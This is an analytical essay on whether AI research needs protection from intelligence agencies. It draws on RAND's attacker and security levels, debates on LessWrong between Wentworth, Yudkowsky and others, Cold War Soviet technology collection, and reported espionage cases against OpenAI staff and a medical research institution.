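# When AI research needs security against intelligence agencies

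## State adversaries, and what there is to steal from AI research

A theorist who studies how neural networks learn may keep years of unpublished notes in an ordinary cloud document protected only by a password. A company that has trained one of the world's leading AI models keeps the model on servers and pays a security team to watch them. Criminals seeking a ransom or rivals seeking a short cut might target the company, or conceivably the theorist, and good commercial security will stop most of them. State adversaries are harder to stop. These are intelligence agencies, or groups working for them, that actively try to get into a particular target or field of research. Protecting against them costs far more, and most research groups never attempt it. Whether they should depends first on what a spy could take from them and how much effort a state can put into taking it.

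### Weights, insights and unpublished theory

The most obvious thing to steal is the model itself. A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a thief would need about 44 hours to copy out over a steady connection of 100 megabits per second. Defenders therefore know which files to guard and can watch for a large transfer. They can also confine the weights to data centres. Developers still sometimes keep copies on researchers' laptops, according to *Security*, a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI has put online, but the speaker expected weights to move into data centres.

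The knowledge of how to build such a model is much harder to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research institute RAND, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems materially better or cheaper. Past examples include the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model is trained further using people's ratings of its answers. The term also covers techniques that make a finished model run faster, but not weights, raw data or common knowledge in the field.

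Some insights fit into a few sentences, while a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. A short insight can be as valuable as a long one. Experts whom the RAND team consulted said the central idea of the transformer was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Most insights exist in several forms at once. A training recipe, for example, is in the code, in internal documents and in the memories of the people who worked it out, so a spy can copy the code, steal a document or get one of those people to talk. Outsiders can sometimes infer part of a model's design without stealing anything, by studying its published test results, its answers and its response times.

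Unpublished theory is the easiest to copy. A theorist's notes might come to a few hundred kilobytes, stored in a cloud document and some emails, with the rest in the theorist's head. But a thief who has the file does not yet have anything that works. RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight includes conceptual breakthroughs only if they improve AI systems. A theory of how networks learn may never do so, and the theorist often cannot tell whether it will. If it later leads to a better way to train models, it will have become an algorithmic insight.

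China's Ministry of State Security has warned graduate students that foreign intelligence services have long coveted theses, research topics and experimental data (金羊网, *境外间谍机关围猎涉密研究生*, 2026). But the ministry was addressing students in any field who handle state secrets, so its warning is weak evidence that these services want the work of a machine learning theorist with no such access.

### Five grades of attacker

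The usual scale for the effort behind an attack comes from an earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024). It has five grades, called operational capacities and numbered OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the scale unchanged.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers |
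| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

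The grades describe operations, and apply only loosely to organisations. A skilled hacking group that attacks at random, or gives a target low priority, counts as OC2 for that attack, even if it is capable of more. So a research group that learns a foreign agency is interested in its work still does not know which grade of operation it faces.

The budget and staff grow only tenfold from OC3 to OC4. A rich criminal syndicate could perhaps find the money, but it could not buy the state resources that RAND also includes at OC4, such as legal cover and the interception of communications. At OC5 the maximum budget is a hundred times larger than at OC4, and the attackers can use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades.

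OC4 operations are also fairly common. According to the RAND definitions, the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 of them a year. A hundred at full strength would occupy 10,000 people and cost $1 billion, as much as one OC5 operation may cost. So a leading state can assign 100 specialists for a year to a target well down its list of priorities, whereas OC5 operations are for a handful of targets in the world.

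### Five levels of defence

Each grade of attacker has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. A system at SL1 can probably stop an amateur, one at SL3 a criminal syndicate or an insider acting alone, and one at SL4 most standard operations by leading states. RAND expects a system at SL4 to "likely thwart" most attacks of its grade, but says only that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of those at its own grade, so even a system that fully meets SL5 is not guaranteed to be secure.

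The 2024 security levels covered only model weights. The 2026 report adds a parallel set for insights, and calls the two sets weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5) and insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). To protect its insights, an organisation has to secure the underlying models first, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. It then has to add further measures. A company that believes spies are more likely to target its weights than its insights might reasonably choose different levels for each, such as WSL4 and ISL2.

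Insights are harder to defend than weights at any given level. From WSL2 upwards, weights stay on servers and off local devices such as laptops, which removes whole categories of attack. No similar rule could cover insights, since researchers must know them to do their work. The measures at ISL1 and ISL2 are close to ordinary good practice, but those at ISL4 and ISL5 would change how an organisation works daily, and some might need a government's help.

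All these levels are based more on judgement than on measurement. For the insight levels, the RAND team gathered the views of 20 specialists around a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, asked them which attack methods were feasible for each grade of attacker, and adjusted the levels where attack and defence seemed out of balance. The results are careful estimates, and a system that meets the SL4 requirements may still be breached by an OC4 operation.

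### What states can do that criminals and rivals cannot

Intelligence officers face less legal risk than other attackers. A criminal who breaks into a laboratory's network may go to prison, and a company that steals from a competitor may face a lawsuit that costs more than the secret was worth. An intelligence officer works under orders and usually within the laws of their own country. Exposure can embarrass the agency but may not end the operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack, including the military takeover of a site.

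A state can also tap the networks that everyone else uses to communicate. An intercepted call may reveal an entire research insight, but it is at best one step in a longer operation to steal a model's weights, because two terabytes of numbers are too much to convey in conversation.

The ability to recruit insiders separates intelligence agencies from other attackers less clearly. The specialists RAND consulted ranked human intelligence, the use of people as sources, as their top concern and rated it highly feasible for attackers at every level, since a criminal can also bribe an engineer. RAND places a disgruntled employee who acts alone at OC3, because such a person has few resources but a lot of access. An intelligence agency's advantage is a staff of professional recruiters who can take their time.

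中国科技网's *落入间谍陷阱的他，“自救”成功* (2026), a case history from China's Ministry of State Security, describes the gradual recruitment of a researcher surnamed Zhang. He had worked on a classified project during his doctorate and then took a postdoctoral post abroad. There he met a foreigner who claimed to manage projects for an investment consultancy. The man treated him to dinners, presents and trips, then offered him well-paid work as an adviser. The questions were academic at first. When Zhang was about to return to a job in China's defence industry, his contact brought in a colleague, and the two began to ask about his doctoral research and the progress of classified projects. Zhang told them some of what he knew. They kept in touch after his return, until a sudden question about a core component of some equipment alarmed him. He later broke off contact and reported himself. The ministry concluded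 that both contacts were intelligence officers who had targeted him for recruitment since his arrival abroad.

The ministry publishes such stories as warnings and names neither the country nor the university, so outsiders cannot check the details. But the method is familiar, and RAND's catalogue lists bribes and cooperation alongside extortion, seduction and placing a spy as a job candidate. The insider need not be a scientist. 中国科技网's *外包人员下载核心数据提供给间谍被抓 国安部门披露* (2026) describes another of the ministry's cases, in which a research institute had an outside firm maintain its experimental database, without background checks on the staff or any record of what they retrieved. Foreign intelligence recruited one of the technicians, who used remote maintenance rights to download core research data in bulk.

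Patience is most useful against a well-defended target. Criminals need to make a living from theft, so if one company is hard to rob, they can move on to an easier one. A state that wants a particular secret can't switch targets, but it can keep trying for years. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives the example of the F-35 fighter aircraft. Its intellectual property alone cost more than $50 billion, so its owners had good reason to protect it, but China still obtained many of the plans and designs.

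### Any state can be the adversary

Any state with a capable intelligence agency could steal AI research. Discussions of AI security in English mostly focus on theft by China, but for a Chinese laboratory the obvious candidate is the United States. The CIA has openly advertised for Chinese informants, a campaign that China's Ministry of State Security dismissed as "laughable and absurd" (Li, 2025, *State security ministry denounces CIA's recruitment of 'Chinese spies'*). Each government now accuses the other of stealing home-grown technology, according to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

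The Chinese government has tightened restrictions on travel by the country's AI researchers. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States, over fears of data leaks, technology theft and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. By May 2026, leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that some were asked to surrender their passports to their employers.

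Formal rules followed on 15 September 2026, when Chinese authorities gained the power to stop citizens from leaving the country if they break technology-export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security (ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, 2026). Later that month, *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) summarised a Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed approval to travel abroad, even for short trips. The requirement was not a blanket ban, and it was unclear how many families it covered.

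Much of this comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and the travel curbs are also meant to keep foreign companies from hiring the engineers away, so they don't prove that American spies have stolen from a Chinese laboratory. The curbs do indicate that Beijing thinks it could lose what its engineers know. Alibaba and DeepSeek have released the weights of many of their models for anyone to download, so limiting their engineers' travel makes little sense except to protect that knowledge.

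RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out what it would take to keep a secret from each grade of attacker, but leaves each organisation to decide which of its secrets are worth that effort. The company with the leading model and the theorist with the cloud document both have to make that decision, and they may well reach different answers about whether they need SL4 or SL5 or can stop at a lower level.

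## The argument that most AI research does not need protection from spies

John Wentworth, an AI alignment theorist, considered this decision from a theorist's position in *Principles of Privacy for Alignment Research*, a July 2022 essay on the web forum LessWrong. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Wentworth thinks its hard parts are largely about understanding how intelligence works, and that anyone who understands this better is also likely to see ways to make AI more capable. A theorist who publishes might therefore help somebody build a powerful AI that nobody can control.

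Wentworth means this kind of harm throughout, rather than lost sales or a lost military lead. If a spy copies a theorist's notes and nobody builds anything from them, he would not count the theft as harmful.

He was tentative about his conclusions, writing that "in general I do not much trust my own judgment on security matters" and asking readers to argue with him. Several did, and one persuaded him to change his mind on an important point.

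The essay describes three models of privacy, which Wentworth calls "nobody cares", "keep it to yourself" and "active adversary". They range from taking no precautions to security that might stop an intelligence agency. The right model for a researcher depends on how directly the work could make AI more capable and who is likely to want it.

### Research that nobody reads

Under the "nobody cares" model, privacy takes no effort. Wentworth observes that hardly anyone reads most research. He puts the median number of citations, excluding self-citations, at about zero, and the median number of people who will go to any trouble to use a paper at zero. He also thinks most people who cite a paper have not read all of it. An idea therefore spreads like a disease that is dying out, because each person who picks it up passes it on to fewer than one other on average. If ten people read a paper and each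 interests half a person on average, they bring in 5 more readers, who bring in 2.5 more, and so on, for a total of about 20.

AI engineers have particular reason to ignore theory because their field is full of clever ideas that don't work. Even a good idea usually takes months of work to improve a real system, and it often requires insights or tools that don't exist yet. Wentworth calls this the theory-practice gap. Most engineers know about it, so before trying an idea they wait for a "flashy demo", a public demonstration that the idea works, which they take as a sign that someone has already crossed the gap. In a comment under the essay, Wentworth guessed that if he published every insight needed for an advance but no demonstration, the average time before a stranger built it would shorten by perhaps 20 per cent.

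A researcher with a reputation for interesting work can attract readers to a speculative idea before anyone has shown that it works. So Wentworth advises most alignment theorists not to worry much about privacy, provided that they publish no flashy demos, are little known outside their field and are not working on anything that would directly make AI much more capable.

He admits that this protection is weak. Nothing else protects the work if someone does take an interest, so a theorist who relies on being uninteresting has to stay that way for as long as the old work might matter. The protection also depends on readers being short of time, and one commenter pointed out that an AI system trained on text from the internet can read everything a theorist has ever posted. The commenter thought this was mostly good, since it could make AI better at alignment research, but worried that a system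 might also learn about deception that way. Wentworth replied that it made very little difference, because an AI capable of taking over the world could work out the ideas for itself.

### Research to keep quiet about

Research that would improve AI at once needs more protection than obscurity. If a theorist finds a change to the training process that makes models much better, and only twenty people read about it, one of them might still try it, see a large gain and build a demonstration that draws everyone else's attention. Wentworth wants nobody to try such an idea in public, so his policy under the "keep it to yourself" model is not to publish it, and possibly not to show it to anyone.

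But he sees no need for extreme measures, because he assumes that the research would still be one contribution among many and would not immediately produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. He would not be very worried if a government read his Google Docs, since a spy agency would presumably not share what it found with the public. Under this model, a password-protected cloud document is about secure enough for the theorist's notes.

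A theorist's private idea can still leak through colleagues. Wentworth thinks it is fairly safe to share such ideas with people in the same research community, because anyone who passed one on would damage their own reputation. He would be more careful about sharing a program that might be dangerous to run. He argues that alignment researchers are no better than other people at telling safe programs from dangerous ones, and that few of them take much care over what they run.

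Other people may have had the same idea. If ten people have it independently, and each has a one in ten chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is about 65 per cent. Whoever publishes will tend to underestimate the danger or not mind it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Wentworth is fairly relaxed about it, because an idea that many people have had is unlikely to stay secret for long whatever any of them does.

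He expects most secrecy to be temporary. A researcher can keep an idea private long enough to test it on something small, and will usually find that it doesn't matter much. But a successful test makes the notes more valuable to a thief, because they now contain a method and evidence that it works, rather than a guess that an agency would have to develop at its own expense. This closes part of the theory-practice gap. If the gain is large enough, keeping quiet may no longer be enough.

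### Who needs to worry about spies

The "active adversary" model is for research that must stay secret even from people who are trying to steal it, such as intelligence agencies. Wentworth doesn't explain how to achieve that, because he doesn't think he is good at it. He asks instead who needs to, and his argument comes down to five steps:

1. Spying is expensive, so an agency will not have a person examine a theorist's work unless something has drawn its attention.
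2. Reputation and public demonstrations draw attention, and most theorists have neither.
3. Groups that steal secrets seldom publish them, so stolen research is unlikely to reach the wider world.
4. A theft therefore does serious harm only if the agency itself could use the research to build something dangerous.
5. The agency could do that only if the research gave it very large gains immediately, with no significant theory-practice gap left to cross.

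Wentworth concludes that a researcher needs extreme security only when an adversary is plausibly likely to pay attention and the research might allow "immediate and direct and very large capability gains". The first condition comes from the first two steps of the argument, and the second comes from the other three. He hopes that both will rarely hold at once.

Wentworth gives no evidence for the premises, several of which he qualifies with "presumably". The first concerns the cost of a person's time, which may not be much of an obstacle for a large state. By RAND's figures, a leading cyber power can spare an OC4 operation for a fairly minor target, and software that searches documents in bulk needs even fewer people. Wentworth expects that even an agency with a first-rate machine learning laboratory would ignore most theory, for the same reasons that other engineers do. In 2022 he doubted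 that any agency had one.

Wentworth mentions one exception to the third premise, the investigative journalist, who obtains secrets to publish them. An agency could also hand stolen research to companies in its own country. The research would remain unpublished, but people who know how to build AI would have it.

The conclusion also depends on what counts as harm. A company that mainly fears a foreign competitor is harmed as soon as the thief can build a better product, which may be long before the thief can build anything that threatens the world. To use Wentworth's test, such a company would have to replace his second condition with a much weaker one.

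### The argument as an expected loss

Wentworth's essay contains no formula, but his reasoning fits one. The following is a reconstruction:

Expected loss = p(attention) × p(theft at security level L) × [harm from the thief's own use + p(spread) × harm from spread] + cost(L)

Here p(attention) is the probability that an adversary takes an interest in the research, and p(theft at security level L) is the probability that it then steals the research despite defences of that level. A theft can cause harm through the thief's own use of the research and, with probability p(spread), through the research spreading to others. The last term, cost(L), is the cost of the defences. The best security level minimises the total.

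Wentworth's first two premises imply that p(attention) is near zero for an unknown theorist with nothing to demonstrate. His third implies that p(spread) is near zero, which makes the expected harm from spread negligible, however large the harm itself would be. For most theory, the theory-practice gap makes the harm from the thief's own use small as well. The total is then almost entirely cost(L), so the theorist should choose the security level that minimizes it. None of the premises concerns p(theft at security level L), so the argument would work even if an agency could read the theorist's notes whenever it liked.

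A critic would have to show both that agencies notice theorists and that the thief, or someone who later obtains the work, could do real damage with it. Because the terms multiply, the loss is still small if the stolen work is useless to the agencies.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much more the company gains from security than the theorist. Suppose that strong security would lower an interested agency's chance of success from 90 per cent to 30 per cent. For a theorist with a one in a thousand chance of attracting attention, whose work could do $10 million of harm if stolen, the expected saving is 0.001 × 0.6 × $10 million, or $6,000, which would not pay for much security. For a company with a 90 per cent chance of attracting attention and $10 billion at stake, the expected saving is $5.4 billion.

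The formula also shows a weakness in the two-condition test. Suppose the theorist's notes could do $1 trillion of harm, and the chance that an adversary looks at them is still one in a thousand. The expected saving is then $600 million, even though no adversary is "plausibly likely" to look. A very large harm can therefore justify strong security even when the first condition fails. The test works as a rule of thumb for ordinary theory, where the possible harm is modest, but it is less reliable for work that an adversary might use to cause a catastrophe.

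In practice, the terms also tend to rise together. A public demonstration makes an agency more likely to notice a research group. It is also evidence that the group's methods work, so a thief would have less left to do. A group that meets one of Wentworth's conditions through a demonstration may well be close to meeting the other.

Security can also draw attention. Schneier (2013), in *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, reported research suggesting that people may assume secret information is valuable without examining it. The studies tested how people judge secret and public information about foreign policy, so they are weak evidence about how intelligence officers choose their targets. A commenter on Wentworth's essay gave an example closer to espionage. During the Second World War, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin to urge work on an atomic bomb, arguing in part that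 Western journals had abruptly stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

If new security measures halve an agency's chance of success but double the chance that it takes an interest, the researcher's overall risk is unchanged. The danger of attracting interest is greatest for a group that has published a lot and suddenly stops. The commenter relayed a half-serious suggestion that such a group keep publishing under the same names but make the content worthless. A theorist who never published their notes does not attract attention this way, because there is no sudden stop to notice.

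Besides money, cost(L) includes the ways secrecy hinders research. The same commenter had considered complete secrecy and mostly decided against it. The comment argued that any solution to the alignment problem will probably come from a group, and that people who work in private find it harder to collaborate and recruit. Many would also struggle to get funding if they could not show their work. The commenter thought there was a real danger that early alignment research would contribute to a catastrophe, but still concluded that most of it should be public.

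### A project that does need the protection

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), posted on the same forum two months before Wentworth's essay, is much more demanding. It lists what an organisation would need to build AGI safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote it in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a good project would look like. Some of the institute's staff had wanted to release it for years, but they never managed a revision they were happy with and eventually published it with little editing.

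One of the six requirements is operational security, which means the project must be able to stop Russian intelligence, for example, from taking its code or any information that would let someone recreate it within about a year. Yudkowsky describes four grades of operational security. The lowest keeps strangers from wandering through the building. The next requires the project to encrypt its work and have those with access sign confidentiality agreements, which is enough to keep out "your little brother".

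He considers only the third grade adequate. It requires every project member to pass screening like that for a government security clearance, and the code to run in a guarded server room with no connection to outside networks, not on a commercial cloud service. Even this grade is meant only to prevent a major government from stealing the work unnoticed "without a nonroutine effort". That is close to RAND's SL4, which is also aimed at standard operations, and falls short of SL5. The highest grade is military protection, but he suspects that seeking it would do more harm than good, because the project would struggle to trust anyone powerful enough to provide it.

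Yudkowsky bases the requirement on a forecast that the project will have an AGI for at least a year before it can use it safely for the task he considers essential, which is to prevent anyone else from destroying the world with another one. During that time, anyone with the code could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and cause a catastrophe. He thinks this would certainly happen if the code leaked widely.

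He thinks a leak to several intelligence agencies or commercial spies would very probably end the same way, because each would fear the others and at least one would misjudge the danger. The arithmetic is the same as for ten people with one idea. If five agencies each had a one in five chance of misjudging the danger, the chance that at least one did would be about two in three. This could happen without any of them publishing anything, so Wentworth's point that spies keep what they steal to themselves does not address this risk.

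Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to, because they have different projects in mind. Wentworth is thinking of a theorist whose ideas may never work, while Yudkowsky is thinking of an organisation with running code, a lead of a year or more over less careful rivals, and the money and staff to compete with the largest companies. Intelligence agencies would almost certainly notice such an organisation, and they could use what they stole almost immediately. It therefore meets both of Wentworth's conditions, and by his test it would also need extreme security. The 2017 document does not imply that a lone theorist with no code needs that level of security.

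Yudkowsky and Wentworth seem to differ over how much a leaked idea is worth. Yudkowsky expects that if such a project's key ideas and design lessons got out, someone could build an uncontrollable AGI with a tenth of the labour and in less time. Wentworth guessed that publishing every insight behind an advance would shorten the wait by about a fifth. But Yudkowsky is describing lessons from people who have already crossed the theory-practice gap by building a working system, whereas Wentworth was describing publication without a demonstration. Wentworth is vague about how wide the gap must be, but the one-year limit in the 2017 document gives a rough threshold. If a spy could get from the stolen material to working code within a year, the gap is probably too narrow to rely on.

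People disagree about whether an intelligence agency could do that work. Yudkowsky guessed in 2017 that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic spying, could match a good corporate AI laboratory if it started then. A commenter called lc thought this far too generous. The commenter argued that the NSA does well at tasks such as finding an unknown flaw in a brand of router because even managers without technical knowledge can see whether the attempt succeeded. Those managers would find research much harder to judge, and lc expected to be able to pass off floundering as a breakthrough despite barely knowing how to use the standard AI software. This is an outsider's opinion about original research, and an agency that had stolen a finished system would have much less research to do.

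### Readers who know what to look for

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, raised the objection that changed Wentworth's mind. Byrnes agreed that most AI engineers follow whatever is fashionable or immediately useful, but he worried instead about a few pioneers who are working on the next big idea long before it arrives. They search for insights where most people don't look, and they recognise a good one without a demonstration.

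Byrnes compared them to someone trying to build the first rocket while everybody else follows a contest between fast trains. The rocket builder can't get further without better heat-resistant tiles, so he ignores news about trains and reads everything about tiles, however obscure. Ideally, Byrnes thought, alignment researchers would work out the whole path to AGI, tell nobody, and then avoid publishing anything that was part of it. He admitted that working out the path would be hard.

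Wentworth accepted most of this. He already expected a small group of pioneers to develop AGI, and he thought they might well notice his own work on abstraction. So little technical work exists on the subject that anyone looking for it could easily find his, and a pioneer who spent a few days on the theory could probably see its value. He hoped that people who searched so widely would also come across the arguments about the dangers of AI. Someone pointed out in reply that readers can take the useful parts of a writer's work and ignore the warnings, as alignment researchers do with writers they disagree with. Wentworth concluded that obscurity gives weaker protection against pioneers than against most people.

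The objection weakens the "nobody cares" model more than the argument about spies. A pioneer can read published work and needs a spy only for what a theorist has not published. But a pioneer who works for or advises an agency can name an obscure theorist whose published papers suggest that the unpublished ones are worth having, so the agency no longer has to choose its targets by reputation. That theorist's p(attention) could be well above zero even without a demonstration or fame. The harm from a theft would still depend on how much work remained.

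Another commenter thought that relying on obscurity was self-defeating, because work that nobody cares about can't help with alignment either. A theorist's work can only do good if the people who build AGI use it, and even a theorist who expected to join them would need to be well enough known to attract money and talent. Other researchers also have to build on the work, so the field has to grow. Many of the people it needs are in ordinary computer science, and some of them will join only if the work can win them recognition there. The commenter preferred to publish and accept the risk, because AI built on theoretical understanding, even if it arrives sooner, is more likely to turn out well than AI built by trial and error.

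Wentworth replied that research can reach the right people without becoming popular. Someone who works seriously on alignment will eventually ask certain questions and look for the answers, while an engineer who only wants more powerful AI is less likely to ask them. He also thought that the tools for examining what goes on inside a trained model must spread widely, because many people have to use them, but that the theory behind them need not. He conceded that a growing field would make all alignment work more visible, which is a problem for anyone relying on obscurity. The commenter was not fully persuaded, and could imagine developers who would use alignment research if it were famous but would otherwise build a dangerous AI without it.

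Wentworth's reply works only if people trying to make AI safe look for different things from people trying to make it powerful. His own work on abstraction is a poor example of this difference, since he had told Byrnes that such theory was just what he would expect an AGI pioneer to look for.

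## What draws an intelligence agency to a research group

Byrnes's pioneer can find an obscure paper because the pioneer already knows what is missing. Intelligence officers rarely know what is missing in AI, but they can ask engineers who do. Governments turn the answers into collection requirements, which are lists of the information they want their spies to obtain. Wentworth's first two premises are that agencies will not pay a person to examine an unknown theorist's work and that only reputation or a public demonstration draws their attention. Collection requirements are a problem for both premises, because an officer with a requirement to fill may look for work on a subject before anyone in the agency has heard of the people doing it.

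### Orders from the engineers

The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) is a detailed public account of how such lists worked during the Cold War. It describes how the Soviet Union gathered Western technology for its weapons. The Pentagon released it without naming an author, but the CIA probably wrote it. In *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, enclosed a copy and told the recipient that "you may find the graphics and style familiar".

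Design bureaus in 12 Soviet defence industries asked for particular Western documents or machines. The Military Industrial Commission, whose members included the ministers in charge of those industries, turned the requests into requirements and assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors. Under one requirement, the KGB was to obtain documents, dated 1974 or later, on three models of IBM mainframe. The commission also approved more than 200,000 roubles (about $560,000) for research documents on American missile defence.

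By the early 1980s the commission was issuing 3,000 to 5,000 new, amended or reapproved requirements a year. Collectors wholly or partly met about a third of them each year, but the total was growing by 15 per cent a year. Some requirements named the firms, and sometimes the people, that had the material. A designer who had read an obscure engineer's paper could therefore, in principle, have made that engineer a KGB target.

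Prominence still mattered a good deal. The Pentagon document ranks the 100 largest American defence contractors of 1983 by the value of their contracts, and again by how often Soviet officials named them as a source of something they needed. The six largest contractors were all in the Soviet top eight. But Soviet engineers also wanted the knowledge of organisations that sold less to the Pentagon. The chemical company Du Pont, 80th by contract value, came tenth on the Soviet list, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 71st by value, came 13th.

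The number of American universities on the lists rose from about 20 in the late 1970s to more than 60 in the early 1980s. Several were listed more for their work in a particular subject than for their general fame. The requirements included Cincinnati and Kentucky as well as MIT and Carnegie Mellon for new alloys, and Denver as well as Princeton for laser and particle-beam weapons.

The commission mostly wanted applied technology and engineering from universities, which supports Wentworth's expectation that an agency would pass over most theory. But the Soviet State Committee for Science and Technology issued its own requirements for what to collect from American universities, and those were mainly for fundamental research.

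American officials were arguing for tighter export controls when they released this account, so they had a reason to make the Soviet effort look large, though many of the figures seem to come from the Soviet programme's own records. The figures are 40 years old, and no comparable list from a present-day agency is public. The 1985 document lists "artificial intelligence systems" among the technologies that American officials thought the Soviets were likely to target.

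### Reading first, stealing later

Soviet collectors acquired about 100,000 documents a year, of which roughly 90 per cent were unclassified. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), the State Committee usually tried open and legal means first, and asked the intelligence services to obtain the technology secretly if those failed.

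China has built a much larger system for reading what foreigners publish. According to CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University, about 100,000 people work in it as collectors, analysts and field operatives. The staff include experts in all the relevant disciplines. The system rests on statutes dating from 1958 and helped China develop nuclear weapons. Chinese agencies turn to open sources first, whereas American agencies mainly use them to support secret sources.

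Wentworth's first premise doesn't account for a workforce like this, which a government already pays to look at foreign research. Suppose one in a hundred of these people follows AI, and each skims five papers a day for 250 working days a year. They could skim 1.25 million papers a year. The assumptions are invented, and skimming a paper is not the same as understanding it, but a state that wants to know who is working on what has enough staff to find out.

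Intelligence collectors who read published research do no harm to a theorist whose ideas are all in print. Their reading matters more to a theorist who publishes some work and keeps the rest private, because the published papers may reveal both the problem and that the author has stopped short of the answer. Collectors who cannot get the answer openly then have a reason to ask spies for help.

### How high a target must rank

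An agency may never act on an entry in its list. Even the Soviet collectors left two-thirds of their requirements unmet each year. RAND estimates that a leading cyber power can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but these have to cover foreign governments, armed forces, telephone networks and every field of technology.

If a state gave 5 per cent of 100 such operations to AI, it could go after five targets, probably all companies with the best models. If it gave AI 20 per cent, it could go after 20, but chip designers, cloud providers and government laboratories would still come before an independent theorist. RAND's figure is a minimum, and several states can operate at this level, so the true number of targets is larger, but it would have to be far larger to include a theorist with no results.

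Cheaper operations let an agency pursue lower-priority targets. A third of 3,500 Soviet requirements is nearly 1,200 a year, more than ten times RAND's figure for OC4 operations. Many of them needed only a conference ticket or a trade official with a chequebook. A modern agency can likewise send a few deceptive emails for very little money, so it might spend one specialist's afternoon on a theorist who would never justify a year's work by 100 specialists.

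Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that an adversary will want an insight more if it works across many kinds of model and hardware and stays useful for a long time. Some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks before others discover or surpass them, so a year-long operation to steal one would be a waste. A correct theory of how networks learn would apply widely and stay useful for years. But an agency usually cannot tell in advance which theories are correct, so it has to discount the value of each by the chance that it is worthless.

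### A famous product as bait

In May 2024, fewer than ten people received a targeted email. *Security Brief*, published by the email security company Proofpoint, reported that all of them appeared to have a direct connection to one leading American AI organisation. The sender used a free email account and claimed to have trouble with an AI tool. Opening the attachment would have installed software that recorded keystrokes and copied files.

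OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) later identified the targets as the company's own employees. SweetSpecter is researchers' name for the group behind the emails. The sender had posed as a user of ChatGPT, the chatbot that had made OpenAI famous, to have a pretext for approaching its staff.

OpenAI said its security systems blocked the emails before they reached employees' corporate inboxes. The group had also written to some employees at personal addresses, which a company's mail filters don't cover. OpenAI's account does not make clear what happened to those messages.

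Proofpoint was cautious about saying who sent the emails. The software was a variant of a tool that Chinese-speaking attackers typically use, and earlier campaigns had left traces of Chinese, but Proofpoint had no further intelligence to strengthen the link. It could not tie the emails to a specific state objective with high confidence. It thought the sender was probably after unpublished information about generative AI, since the emails went to AI experts, mentioned an AI tool and asked for contact with "technical personnel". Relying on what it called a credible source, OpenAI went a little further and described the group as a suspected China-based adversary.

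The case fits Wentworth's account of attention well. OpenAI had given the most widely noticed public demonstration in the history of AI, and the group then sought information OpenAI had not published. The group was not previously known to have targeted an American AI company. Its known targets had been mostly political bodies in Asia, Africa and the Middle East, along with an American telecommunications company and an international media organisation. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* noted that such a small, precise email campaign is rare.

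The campaign also took few resources. Proofpoint did not consider the software or methods sophisticated, and almost all the addresses the group used across its campaigns appeared to be public. On RAND's scale, these emails look more like an OC2 attempt than an OC4 operation, though the group may have been capable of more. An agency can be interested in a company without making it a high priority.

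Cases like this one become known mainly when the target has a security team or a supplier that monitors its email. Here Proofpoint spotted the emails and used public sources to link the recipients to a single organisation. If an independent theorist had received the same message, nobody would have published a report, whether the theorist deleted it or opened it. The lack of known attacks on obscure researchers is therefore weak evidence that agencies leave them alone.

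In 2025 and 2026 there was still little public evidence that state spies were seeking AI research. The clearest later case began outside the AI companies.

### Spied on for an address or a topic

In September 2023 intruders broke into a server at a North American medical research institution, and they stayed active there until November 2025. Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair (2026) described the operation for Google's threat intelligence group in *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor*. They linked the intruders to China and labelled them UNC6508. UNC6508 had also attacked other medical organisations in the United States and Canada.

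The intruders first collected passwords from software that the institution used to manage its research data. More than a year later, they used those passwords to get into an administrator's account for the whole email system. They then set up a rule that silently sent an outside account a copy of every message matching a list of keywords and email addresses. Organisations normally use this kind of rule to enforce their own policies, and by default it covers everyone in a unit.

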